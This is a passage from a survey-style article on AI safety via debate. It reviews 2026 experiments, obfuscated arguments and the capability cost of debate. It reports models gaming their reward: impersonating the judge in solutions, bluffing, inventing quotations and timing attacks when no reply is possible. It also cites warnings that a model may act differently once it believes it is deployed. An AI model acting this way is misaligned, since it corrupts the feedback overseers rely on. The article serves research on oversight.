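The labels may be another problem. Guan and Hou write that the judge's verdict on the final claim also supplies labels for the claims above it. If they copied the verdict to those claims, obfuscation would work again, because a wrong answer with one false subclaim in ten would usually be labelled correct, and the estimator would learn to rate it as probably correct. They could have avoided this for the original claim by using QuALITY's answer key, but they don't say exactly how they labelled the claims in between.

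### Whether the theorem's conditions held

The theorem requires stable arguments, and Guan and Hou tried to meet this condition by having the judge check each final claim several times. That reduces random mistakes by the judge, but stability depends on how much a claim changes when its subclaims change. If all three subclaims about Marten must be true, ρ is 3 no matter how often the judge checks them. Repeated checks also don't help when the judge makes the same mistake every time. The experiment didn't measure ρ, and the drifting subclaims in the sample debate suggest that many splits had no meaningful ρ.

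The theorem also requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims. Guan and Hou didn't test this. The missing direct-answer baseline would have given a rough indication, because a model that usually fails to answer a question about a passage probably can't answer a whole tree of subclaims about it. The theorem further assumes that the prover chooses which answer to defend. In the experiment, the answer could come from a base model or from random sampling, so the prover may have been assigned wrong answers to defend.

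The training schedule treated the estimator as the follower by giving it five updates for each update to the prover, but five small updates weren't enough to bring it close to its best reply, as a follower's role requires. Even a good Brier score might not have been enough. Suppose half of the prover's subclaims are about quotations and are true 90% of the time, while the other half are about motives and are true 50% of the time. An estimator that assigns 70% to all of them is right on average. But under the original rules, a prover could always pick a quotation, claim that 70% is too low, and gain 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2 on average. More training on the Brier score would eventually close this gap, but the original reward directly penalises the estimator for its errors on the subclaims the prover chooses.

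A poor Brier score doesn't mean the protocol has failed, either. If half the subclaims are true and neither model can tell which, the best possible Brier score is 0.25, yet the prover still can't gain an advantage. To test soundness, researchers would need to measure how much a well-trained prover can gain against the estimator when defending wrong answers.

Guan and Hou also let the estimator give each subclaim an independent probability, whereas the original rules require it to say how the subclaims depend on each other. If a wrong answer rests on ten subclaims and exactly one is false, independent estimates of 90% for each imply that the answer has a 35% chance of being right (0.9<sup>10</sup>). An estimator that has identified the answer as wrong would then have to give inconsistent probabilities or overstate the answer's chance of being right.

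Both the prover and the estimator were short of compute. The theorem lets the estimator use much more computation than the prover. Its limit on the estimator's computation includes the factor *q* × 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 1,536 for three subclaims per split, whereas the experiment used two models of the same size. A trained estimator might need far less than the limit, but 20 prover updates are very few for any kind of reinforcement learning. Larger models took a lot of compute to train. The eight-billion-parameter run used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory and took four days for 120 iterations. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Pfau had argued that the practical relevance of debate depends on how expensive it is to train with.

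Guan and Hou published their study in June 2026, a month before the protocol's inventors corrected the main theorem, and they worked from the uncorrected version. This probably didn't affect the results, because the training didn't use the measure of fragility that the correction changed.

### Failure of the protocol or of the training

Guan and Hou say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, and call the failures structural rather than a result of small scale. But they also list small models and limited compute among the likely causes. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because even the largest model had only eight billion parameters and very little training.

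Guan and Hou claim more in their abstract than their results support. They describe agents that converge to degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But a prover that hardly changed from the original model hasn't converged to a new strategy, and one with mostly negative rewards wasn't exploiting the estimator successfully. They also mention an analysis of the models' internal representations, but the results don't include it.

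Theory gives better support to the broader concern that a debate game can reward honesty and still be a bad way to teach it. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept and have to learn this from the verdicts. They construct cases in which debaters who oppose each other can't learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

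They also find that wrong verdicts can do much more damage than wrong labels in ordinary learning. In some of their cases, a learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess and *k* of the labels are wrong, the best methods make only slightly more than *k* mistakes in the long run. This makes the noisy verdicts that Guan and Hou report a serious problem, though Lechner and colleagues analyse worst cases in a general debate game, not prover-estimator debate itself.

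None of the protocol's inventors seems to have replied publicly to the study. One of them, Brown-Cohen, co-authored the October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues. That protocol would remove one source of trouble, because the opponent doesn't have to learn to estimate probabilities. It would still need a prover that can split claims sensibly and answer the subclaims, which the models in this experiment apparently couldn't do. Li and colleagues report no training experiment.

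Guan and Hou propose a sequence of tests that could distinguish between the possible causes. Researchers would start with claims that a program can check, so that the verdicts are reliable. They would then collect coherent splits, train the estimator on those alone, and freeze it while the prover learns. If a capable prover still failed to learn against a good, fixed estimator, small models and noisy verdicts would no longer be plausible explanations. Researchers would move on to deep trees with deliberately hidden flaws only after joint training worked. The 2026 experiment used shallow trees and planted no such flaws, so it didn't test whether a trained estimator can make obfuscated arguments unprofitable.

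## Language models trained and judged through debate

The small models in the prover-estimator trial barely learned, so that trial couldn't show whether debate limits what a system can learn. Four other studies from 2026 used larger models and a much simpler game. One model writes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In some versions, the first model can reply. No model splits the solution into a tree of subclaims.

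The main earlier result is from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training debaters to win made the judge about four percentage points more accurate, while training a lone advocate brought no such gain.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of the four experiments, which they ran at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, which stayed the same throughout, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that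 level and soon overtook it.

In the simplest version, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob, a copy of the same model, first criticises the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

In a third version, a program instead of a judge checks Alice's final answer against an answer key. This version is the closest in the experiment to an unconstrained system, because Alice gets the reward for a correct answer even if no one could follow her reasoning.

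When the judge worked alone, Alice's reward kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell. Alice had learned judge hacking, which means getting higher scores from the judge without giving better answers. Its most common method was to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

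With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy rose more slowly, but it reached a higher peak and stayed there.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Shortfall against the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 points |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 77.3% | – |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The estimate is rough because it is based on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

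The table understates the practical benefit of debate because it reports the judge-only run at its peak. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and would probably go past that peak.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate levelled off below the answer-key run. Slower progress is unsurprising, since only half of each training batch taught Alice to write solutions and the learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. But Alice seems to have stopped improving after about 40% of the training steps, which suggests that more of the same training wouldn't have closed the gap.

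Kenton and colleagues also tried to make Alice's solutions easier to check by requiring short numbered steps that the judge could go through one at a time. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format left less capacity for the mathematics. If so, this is a small example of how requiring human-judgeable arguments can reduce accuracy, although Alice had no opponent in this run and judge hacking also affected the result.

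### Critics that hack the judge

The word limit on Bob's critiques was necessary because he could hack the judge too. In preliminary runs without it, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors. In one version of the instructions, he was supposed to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but rarely by the end, because he was rewarded only for defeating Alice.

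Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept some dishonesty from Bob because only Alice's opening answer matters. They compare him to a lawyer who has to make the strongest case for one side. But they worry that Bob's word limit may stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. If a valid objection takes 400 words and Bob has 150, the judge may approve a wrong solution even though Bob knows what is wrong with it.

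Bob became less honest when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. He mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. Her replies were also poorly argued, using capital letters and accusations against Bob.

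Another team reported a similar mixture of progress and judge hacking in July 2026. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. For comparison, the team included a run with an answer key and a run without a critic. Debate produced better solutions than the run without a critic but worse ones than the answer-key run. When the team replaced the judge with the same Qwen model that was debating, the runs ended so close together that debate was no longer clearly worse than the answer-key run.

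The judge got worse during training. After the first 50 steps, the Llama judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in strong, emotional language. In four-turn debates, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

Solutions improved even under such a judge because training compared eight attempts at the same question, which favours correct solutions as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is wrong about most correct solutions, but still gives them twice the average reward. An obfuscated argument can remove this advantage by leading the judge to accept correct and wrong solutions equally often.

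The team blamed the rules of its game, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. Possible remedies include penalizing critiques that the proposer can expose as baseless and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. The team hadn't yet tested whether these would work or whether the critic would find another way to exploit the game.

These results come from one random seed, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the questions, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words). Debate may have helped the model use abilities it already had. If so, the results are weak evidence about a ceiling on problems it couldn't yet solve.

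### Choosing the best of many attempts

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied debate in 2026 without training a model. Instead, it used best-of-*N* selection, generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question required about 52,500 responses and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates.

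The test covered 28 questions from three sets: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and miniF2F theorems to prove in Lean. On LiveCodeBench, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. The judge gave higher scores to convincing solutions that didn't work. On ARC-AGI-1, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and miniF2F. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on miniF2F. Extra debate also gives the judge more text, so Arcadia Alignment compared extra debate with letting Sonnet think longer. Debate did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but worse on miniF2F.

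Choosing the strongest of ten critiques or rebuttals brought no measurable improvement over using an ordinary one. If this held in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of training both sides. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice.

Best-of-*N* selection and training probably put different kinds of pressure on the judge. Best-of-*N* selection can only pick from what Sonnet already writes. A model in training can discover a trick on one question and then use it on every other, as Alice did when she impersonated the judge. Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that such tricks spread easily. When they cut the training data to 20%, Alice's ability to please the judge on new problems fell less than her ability to solve them did when she was trained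 with an answer key. A fixed critic may be good enough to choose among ten solutions and still fail during a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also had too few questions to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

The study has no run rewarded on correct answers, but the equivalent for best-of-*N* selection is a grader that always recognises a correct solution. If Sonnet solves a question on a share *p* of independent attempts, the chance that ten attempts include a correct one is

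1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

This is 97% when *p* is 30% and 40% when *p* is 5%. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved on more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts, so a perfect grader would do very well on most of them. Debate seemed to be approaching its maximum on two of the three sets, so a ceiling would have been hard to detect there.

### When a judge can use criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined the judge's verdicts directly. A strong model wrote a solution, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics.

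They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions and is 1 for a perfect judge. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

| Task | Debater / judge | Judge sees only the solution | Proposer also argues for it | Full debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
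| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

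Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight cases as successes because the judge did better with debate than when the proposer argued unopposed. Debate was clearly better than showing the judge only the solution in four cases. In the gpt-oss maths case, the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's arguments.

They describe the difference as a threshold of judge ability. Elasky and colleagues find that two conditions explain it better: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Skill at solving the task doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and hardly benefited.

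The gpt-oss judge often failed to check solutions for itself. When it reached a correct verdict on code, it had verified the solution 82% of the time without a critic, but only 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. In the three pairings that benefited most, the judge verified the solution between 91% and 100% of the time with a critic present.

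Even the good judges relied heavily on the critic. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, so they rarely improved on its opinion. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, or the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The authors suspect that much of the benefit came from judges accepting a capable critic's opinion without scrutiny.

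This would be a serious weakness if the critic had a reason to lie, but in this game the critic could agree with the proposer. One reader objected that the method was a grader with extra help rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The reader also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied that ordinary accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three cases that benefited most.

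The study trained no model and included no run rewarded for correct answers. The best pairing's score of 0.906 out of 1 measures how well the judge labelled solutions. A system trained on those labels could end up better or worse, depending on whether it learned to exploit the mistakes in the labels.

In other experiments too, a stronger judge didn't always benefit more from debate. When Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to decide more accurately, but the sample was small.

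### A weak judge or a hidden flaw

A wrong solution can win a debate because the critic pointed out the mistake but failed to convince the judge. It can also win because the critic couldn't find the mistake, which gave even an excellent judge no basis for rejecting the solution. Both failures lower the score in the same way, but different changes would help with each.

| Change to the experiment | If the judge is too weak | If nobody can find the flaw |
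|---|---|---|
| Use a better judge | Accuracy rises | Little change, unless the judge can find the flaw alone |
| Tell the critic where the flaw is | Little change | Accuracy rises |
| Give the critic more computing time | Little change | Little change, unless the search is small enough to finish |

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) makes a related distinction between two possible effects of harder questions. Judges may make more mistakes without giving debaters any systematic reason to lie, or debaters may lose the advantage of being on the right side and turn to dubious claims.

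Most of the evidence from the four studies points to weak judges. In the July experiments, a better judge was enough to remove the visible shortfall against the answer key. The gpt-oss judges were given critiques but didn't check them. The word limit is also evidence of a weak judge, since Kenton and colleagues needed it only because long critiques fooled the judge.

One result from Kenton and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained Bob separately with access to the answer key, while Alice stayed fixed. In one run, they rewarded him for correctly saying whether Alice's answer was right, and he learned to do this well. In the other, they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and he improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

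Their experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that Bob may have known an answer was wrong without knowing which step was wrong. He could have solved the problem a different way and got a different number, much as the Miller–Rabin test shows that a number is composite without finding its factors. A judge who can't solve the problem would then see two conflicting answers but no specific mistake. To find out, the researchers would need to record whether Bob could identify the faulty step, or tell him where it was and see whether he became more convincing.

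Even if this happened, it wouldn't have been the kind of obfuscation Barnes and Christiano described. Bob could see Alice's whole solution and go through every line. He may have needed more time or skill, but he had little to search.

The same is true of the closest case in the best-of-*N* study, a LiveCodeBench question called abc374_e about buying two kinds of machine as cheaply as possible to reach a required output. One wrong program searched for the best number of small machines by comparing two options and discarding part of the range, which works only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. The strongest critic identified this step as a possible error, but the program gave the right result on every example the critic tried. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing stronger critiques made the results worse on this question.

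Small numbers are enough for a counterexample. Suppose a large machine makes three items and costs 30, a small one makes two and costs 21, and the factory needs 11 items. The cheapest plan is three large machines and one small one, for 111. The program first compares the best plan that uses two small machines, which costs 132, to the best plan that uses four, which costs 114. It therefore discards every plan with fewer than two small machines, including the cheapest, and ends up with 114.

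A short program that tried small numbers could find such a case quickly. Sonnet ran with reasoning turned off, so it had to work through examples while writing the critique. It had also located the faulty step, which it couldn't have done in an obfuscated argument, and lacked only the proof.

### What a test for obfuscation would need

None of the four studies tried to provoke obfuscated arguments. The closest was a run in which Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. At first her mistakes were often obvious, and in one case she wrote that she was supposed to answer wrongly. She then learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem. This is encouraging for problems she could solve, but she was never asked to hide a flaw where Bob couldn't find it.

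Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their game because the analysis behind it assumes one argument, one rebuttal and particular differences in computing power. This is a poor reason, since the problem first appeared in debates with many rounds between people of similar ability. A better reason is that their solutions were short and the critic could read all of them.

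The choice of questions matters for the same reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that debate should have an advantage over ordinary human feedback when the AI systems have a large, complex space of outputs to explore recursively. Competition problems with one-page solutions don't have such a space. UK AISI's list of open research tasks includes creating a dataset of debates for studying obfuscated arguments.

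A suitable test would need recursive debates on questions with known answers. The debaters would often be able to get these answers right, but arguing for them in a form humans can judge would take thousands of steps. Researchers would assign one debater a wrong answer and either train it to win or teach it Barnes and Christiano's recipe. They would have to assign the answer because Alice had the easier option of giving the right one in the DeepMind runs.

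The researchers would also have to know where the flaws are. They could have a program check every leaf after the debate, or plant problems whose solutions only they know. *FindTheFlaws* instead provides long solutions in which someone has already marked the errors. Researchers could use such a dataset to tell whether a critic finds real mistakes or persuades the judge with false ones. But a capable critic may also be able to find an error that an annotator found, so these examples alone can't show that a flaw is infeasible to find.

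Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves and exactly one is false. The researchers would run the same debates under three conditions:

1. The honest debater gets no help.
2. The honest debater gets ten or 100 times as much computing time.
3. The researchers tell the honest debater which leaf is false.

If the honest debater rates the conclusion as almost certainly wrong, finds the false leaf no more often than by guessing, and wins easily once told where it is, then the flaw is hidden and the judge is good enough. A hundred debates would be a reasonable start. In a test of that size, a debater with a 5% chance of finding the leaf in each debate would find it at least once 99.4% of the time, while one that guessed would do so only about 10% of the time.

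The test would also need equally long arguments for correct answers, since otherwise a judge could score perfectly by rejecting every long argument.

Best-of-*N* selection would be too expensive for deep debates. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, adding another turn with 20 responses would raise the number of responses per question from about 50,000 to about a million. Training may be cheaper. The July team estimated that 100 training steps with four-turn debates cost about $250, although longer arguments and stronger models would cost much more.

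Researchers could measure the ceiling by training one model through debate and another with the answer key on the same questions, then comparing their performance as the arguments get longer. Using a judge that can reliably check each step would remove most of the effect of the judge's weakness from the comparison. If obfuscation limits debate, the performance gap should grow with the length of the argument when every step has to be correct, and stay much smaller for equally long arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few errors.

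## How much performance is lost against unconstrained systems

Nobody has yet trained one system through recursive debate and another for results alone, then compared them on questions that need long arguments. In the closest measurement, Google DeepMind's school mathematics experiment, debate peaked 2.6 points below training with an answer key, but the critic could read every line of a solution. A 2025 study summarised by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, reports success rates of 51.7% for overseeing AI systems through debate and 10% for auditing their code. Those rates measure how well the overseers did and don't show how capable a trained system becomes.

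Any estimate of the loss therefore has to rest on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Capable models know some things through compact learned concepts that take them to an answer in a few steps.
2. An argument for the same answer that people can judge may be too long to search for flaws.
3. Debate and amplification reward only answers that survive checking.
4. Training for results alone also rewards the correct answers that debate and amplification leave out.

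If all of this is true, the unconstrained system ends up more capable. The claim about training for results is the weakest part, because many of the tasks in question have no results to train on.

### Knowledge without a short argument

Models almost certainly learn things they can't easily explain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's 2025 report, credits AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds any human's. It adds that a model may act on statistical correlations in a large dataset, or on concepts that have no short description in ordinary language. The report aims for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. By that standard, people should reward a correct forecast even if nobody can put the reasons into words, but debate gives them no way to do so.

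It is less clear how often the human-judgeable argument is too long to search. Li and colleagues proved that a checker of the general kind they studied has to examine nearly every leaf when each step of an argument must hold, but the proof doesn't establish how many useful answers depend on such arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. The judges couldn't read the text under discussion, but the debaters could show them short quotations from it. A debater who can quote the decisive line doesn't need a long argument, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions, which the researchers left to future work.

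In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) are more worried. They think turning what a model has learned from experience into step-by-step arguments might require very large argument trees. This could prevent training from ever reaching honest play, even though honest play would earn the highest reward.

The claim that debate rewards only what survives checking is roughly right. Hubinger points out that some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, perhaps because their arguments have more parts. The true position would then sometimes lose. But a model's behaviour on a question doesn't depend only on the rewards for that question.

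Suppose debate gives reliable rewards on 80% of the training questions, while on the other 20% the right and wrong answers win equally often. The rewards on that 20% average out and teach the model nothing, so its behavior there depends on what it learned from the other 80%. If it learned to give the best answer it knows, it will still give the right answers and no performance is lost, but if it learned to give the best answer it can defend, it may withhold the answers it knows but can't defend. Both behaviors earn the same reward on the reliable 80%, so the debate rewards can't determine which one the model learns.

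Some researchers want to rely on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers accept a flawed training signal and try to arrange the training so that the model draws the right conclusions anyway. According to DeepMind's report, nobody has a good theoretical understanding of how to guarantee this.

### Right answers refused and wrong answers accepted

A judge who can't tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones may accept wrong answers, which reduces safety, or reject right ones, which reduces usefulness. For example, if 70 of 100 long arguments support right answers and the other 30 are obfuscated, a judge who trusts them all accepts 30 wrong answers, and one who rejects them all loses 70 right ones.

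Training changes these numbers. If the judge trusts long arguments, the debaters learn to obfuscate more, and the number of false answers rises above 30. If the judge rejects long arguments, the debaters have a reason to look for shorter or sturdier ones, which may recover some of the 70 lost right answers.

Most repairs to debate therefore try to avoid a loss of safety by accepting a loss of usefulness. For example, Buhl and colleagues describe prover-estimator debate as giving no answer to questions without a stable argument, so it won't be very useful if many important questions lack one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* similarly concludes that if human judges can at least avoid being confidently wrong, debate should still help even where it can't verify the answer.

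Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that shows how developers might trade usefulness for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a closed datacentre. It works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people a week or two, then sends out something like a research paper. A checking model debates the paper *n* times, and the developers use it only if it passes every debate.

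Suppose *n* is 10 and the debates are independent. The middle column below gives an assumed chance of passing one debate.

| Paper | Chance of passing one debate | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 60% |
| Contains a flaw that debaters find half the time | 50% | 0.1% |
| Contains an obfuscated flaw that debaters find 1% of the time | 99% | 90% |

The developers discard 40% of the sound papers to remove nearly all the ordinary bad ones. The same filtering catches almost no papers with obfuscated flaws, and such a paper is more likely to pass than a sound one. The safety case therefore needs a debate protocol that prevents obfuscation, because running more debates isn't enough.

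Refusing unstable arguments doesn't stop every false answer. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each leaf is true but the argument as a whole is invalid. The iceberg debates in 2019 had this problem, and cross-examination dealt with it. Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination rule, and combining the two protocols is still an open problem.

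Refusing too many questions can also do harm indirectly. Hubinger notes that doing nothing is perfectly safe in the narrow sense but doesn't change what would have happened anyway. If a developer's careful system refuses most hard questions, someone else's less careful system may end up doing the work.

### What the unconstrained system learns from

An unconstrained system also needs a signal of which answers were good. That signal can come from automatic checks, recorded results or human approval, and debate's disadvantage depends on which is used.

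| Signal | Example | How debate can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Lean accepts a proof, or a program passes its tests | The check decides the disputed claim |
| Recorded results | Delays on existing transit lines | A debater cites a model's track record |
| Approval | A rater prefers one policy report to another | Debate helps the rater to judge |

DeepMind's report recommends using an automatic check as the reward wherever one exists, in which case nobody needs debate to supply it.

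A debater can sometimes cite a model's track record instead of explaining its predictions. This helps with predicting recorded results, where the performance ceiling seemed most serious because a model may predict well without being able to explain how. Suppose a forecasting model predicts whether 300 transit lines it has never seen will have chronic delays, and gets 285 right. Its accuracy on lines like these is about 95%, give or take 2.5 points. A judge can confirm the record by checking a sample of the forecasts, without understanding the model. A few errors in the record would also make little difference, since 15 of the 285 successes would have to be mistaken before the accuracy fell to 90%.

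Barnes worried that debaters who rely on experience would have to go through the data again for every question. Here developers run the test once, and debaters can cite it repeatedly. In effect, debate gets its performance from an unconstrained system trained on the records.

It also shares that system's weaknesses. The record is weak evidence about a new line that differs from the 300 in some important way. DeepMind's report warns that a model may behave well in training and then do something harmful once it has compelling evidence that it is in real use, which no record of past accuracy rules out.

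An unconstrained system trained only on human approval also learns to produce whatever raters like, whether or not it is right. According to DeepMind's report, reward models, which imitate human raters, give higher scores to longer answers even when they are no better, and tired raters may judge by length too. The report adds that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, which teaches a model to flatter them.

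Debate may produce the more capable system on tasks like these. In the DeepMind mathematics experiment, debate did better than training against a judge alone, and only the run with an answer key outperformed debate.

Better raters help, though perhaps not for long. According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who helped invent both debate and amplification, thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

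### Machine-checked proofs

Formal mathematics is the clearest case where the ceiling doesn't apply. A debate-trained system and an unconstrained one can both earn reward by producing a proof that Lean accepts, even if no person could follow it.

AI-assisted mathematicians were already working this way in autumn 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent a year studying whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and released Lean-verified proofs for related problems, according to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a forum thread still running in 2026.

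A model may correctly predict that a conjecture is true long before it can write a proof. Training on Lean's verdicts doesn't reward that prediction in either a debate system or an unconstrained one, so debate isn't at a disadvantage here.

Formal verification also avoids this problem for only part of mathematics so far, since more than half of OpenAI's October 2026 results came without a complete Lean proof.

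Software tests are a weaker check. One reader of a 2024 forum post on AI oversight gave the example of an agent that adds a feature to a program and runs tests. The tests may show that the feature works, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the new code opens a security hole. A critic who finds a hole can demonstrate it with a single malicious input. If there is no hole, the honest side has a harder job. In a program with 1,000 functions, the claim that none is vulnerable depends on all 1,000, so it is as fragile as a proof with 1,000 steps. Debate can therefore use tests to judge whether the feature works, but still faces the ceiling when judging whether the code is safe.

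### Long-range plans and expert judgement

The hardest tasks have no automatic check, no results within a useful time and no argument that is short or robust enough to search. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, gives the example of long reports on public policy or scientific experimentation, which are hard to give good feedback on without understanding the science or its implications. Buhl and colleagues add research taste and research plans, which may be hard to defend by deduction. This is a difficulty for their safety case because its purpose is to supervise an AI researcher.

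Suppose a laboratory has to choose between two five-year research programmes. An experienced director may draw on hundreds of earlier projects to form a well-founded preference. The laboratory will see results only after five years, and only for the programme it chose.

A track record is also hard to build. If the director made 20 such choices and 15 turned out well, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. An AI system could make thousands of recommendations, but each one would still take five years to test.

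The unconstrained system has the same shortage of results, but it could still have an advantage if skills from shorter tasks carry over to long plans. A system that has run thousands of small research projects, with a reward for each success, might develop good judgment about large ones. Developers can give a debate-trained system the same practice, but if they then train it to defend its long-range plans before a judge, it may learn to prefer plans it can defend.

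In his 2020 survey of proposals, Hubinger considers several designs between these extremes. One of them, recursive reward modelling, trains AI assistants to help people evaluate a more capable system. That system could learn long-term strategies and consider ideas that no human would produce, which might make it more capable than one trained by amplification. The extra performance comes from the behaviour that people are least able to check, and Hubinger warns that both features could be dangerous.

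Another design starts with an agent that developers train for results. A second model learns to tell a person everything they need to predict what the agent will do. The developers then discard the agent and keep the second model, in an attempt to put the unconstrained system's knowledge into a form people can use. But in the ideal case, the finished system is still equivalent to amplification's goal, a tree of humans consulting one another. Developers would lose any knowledge the agent had that no explanation could convey.

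### What each method gives up

The methods described so far lose performance in different places, and some keep their performance by giving up safety.

| Method | Tasks it covers | Computing cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
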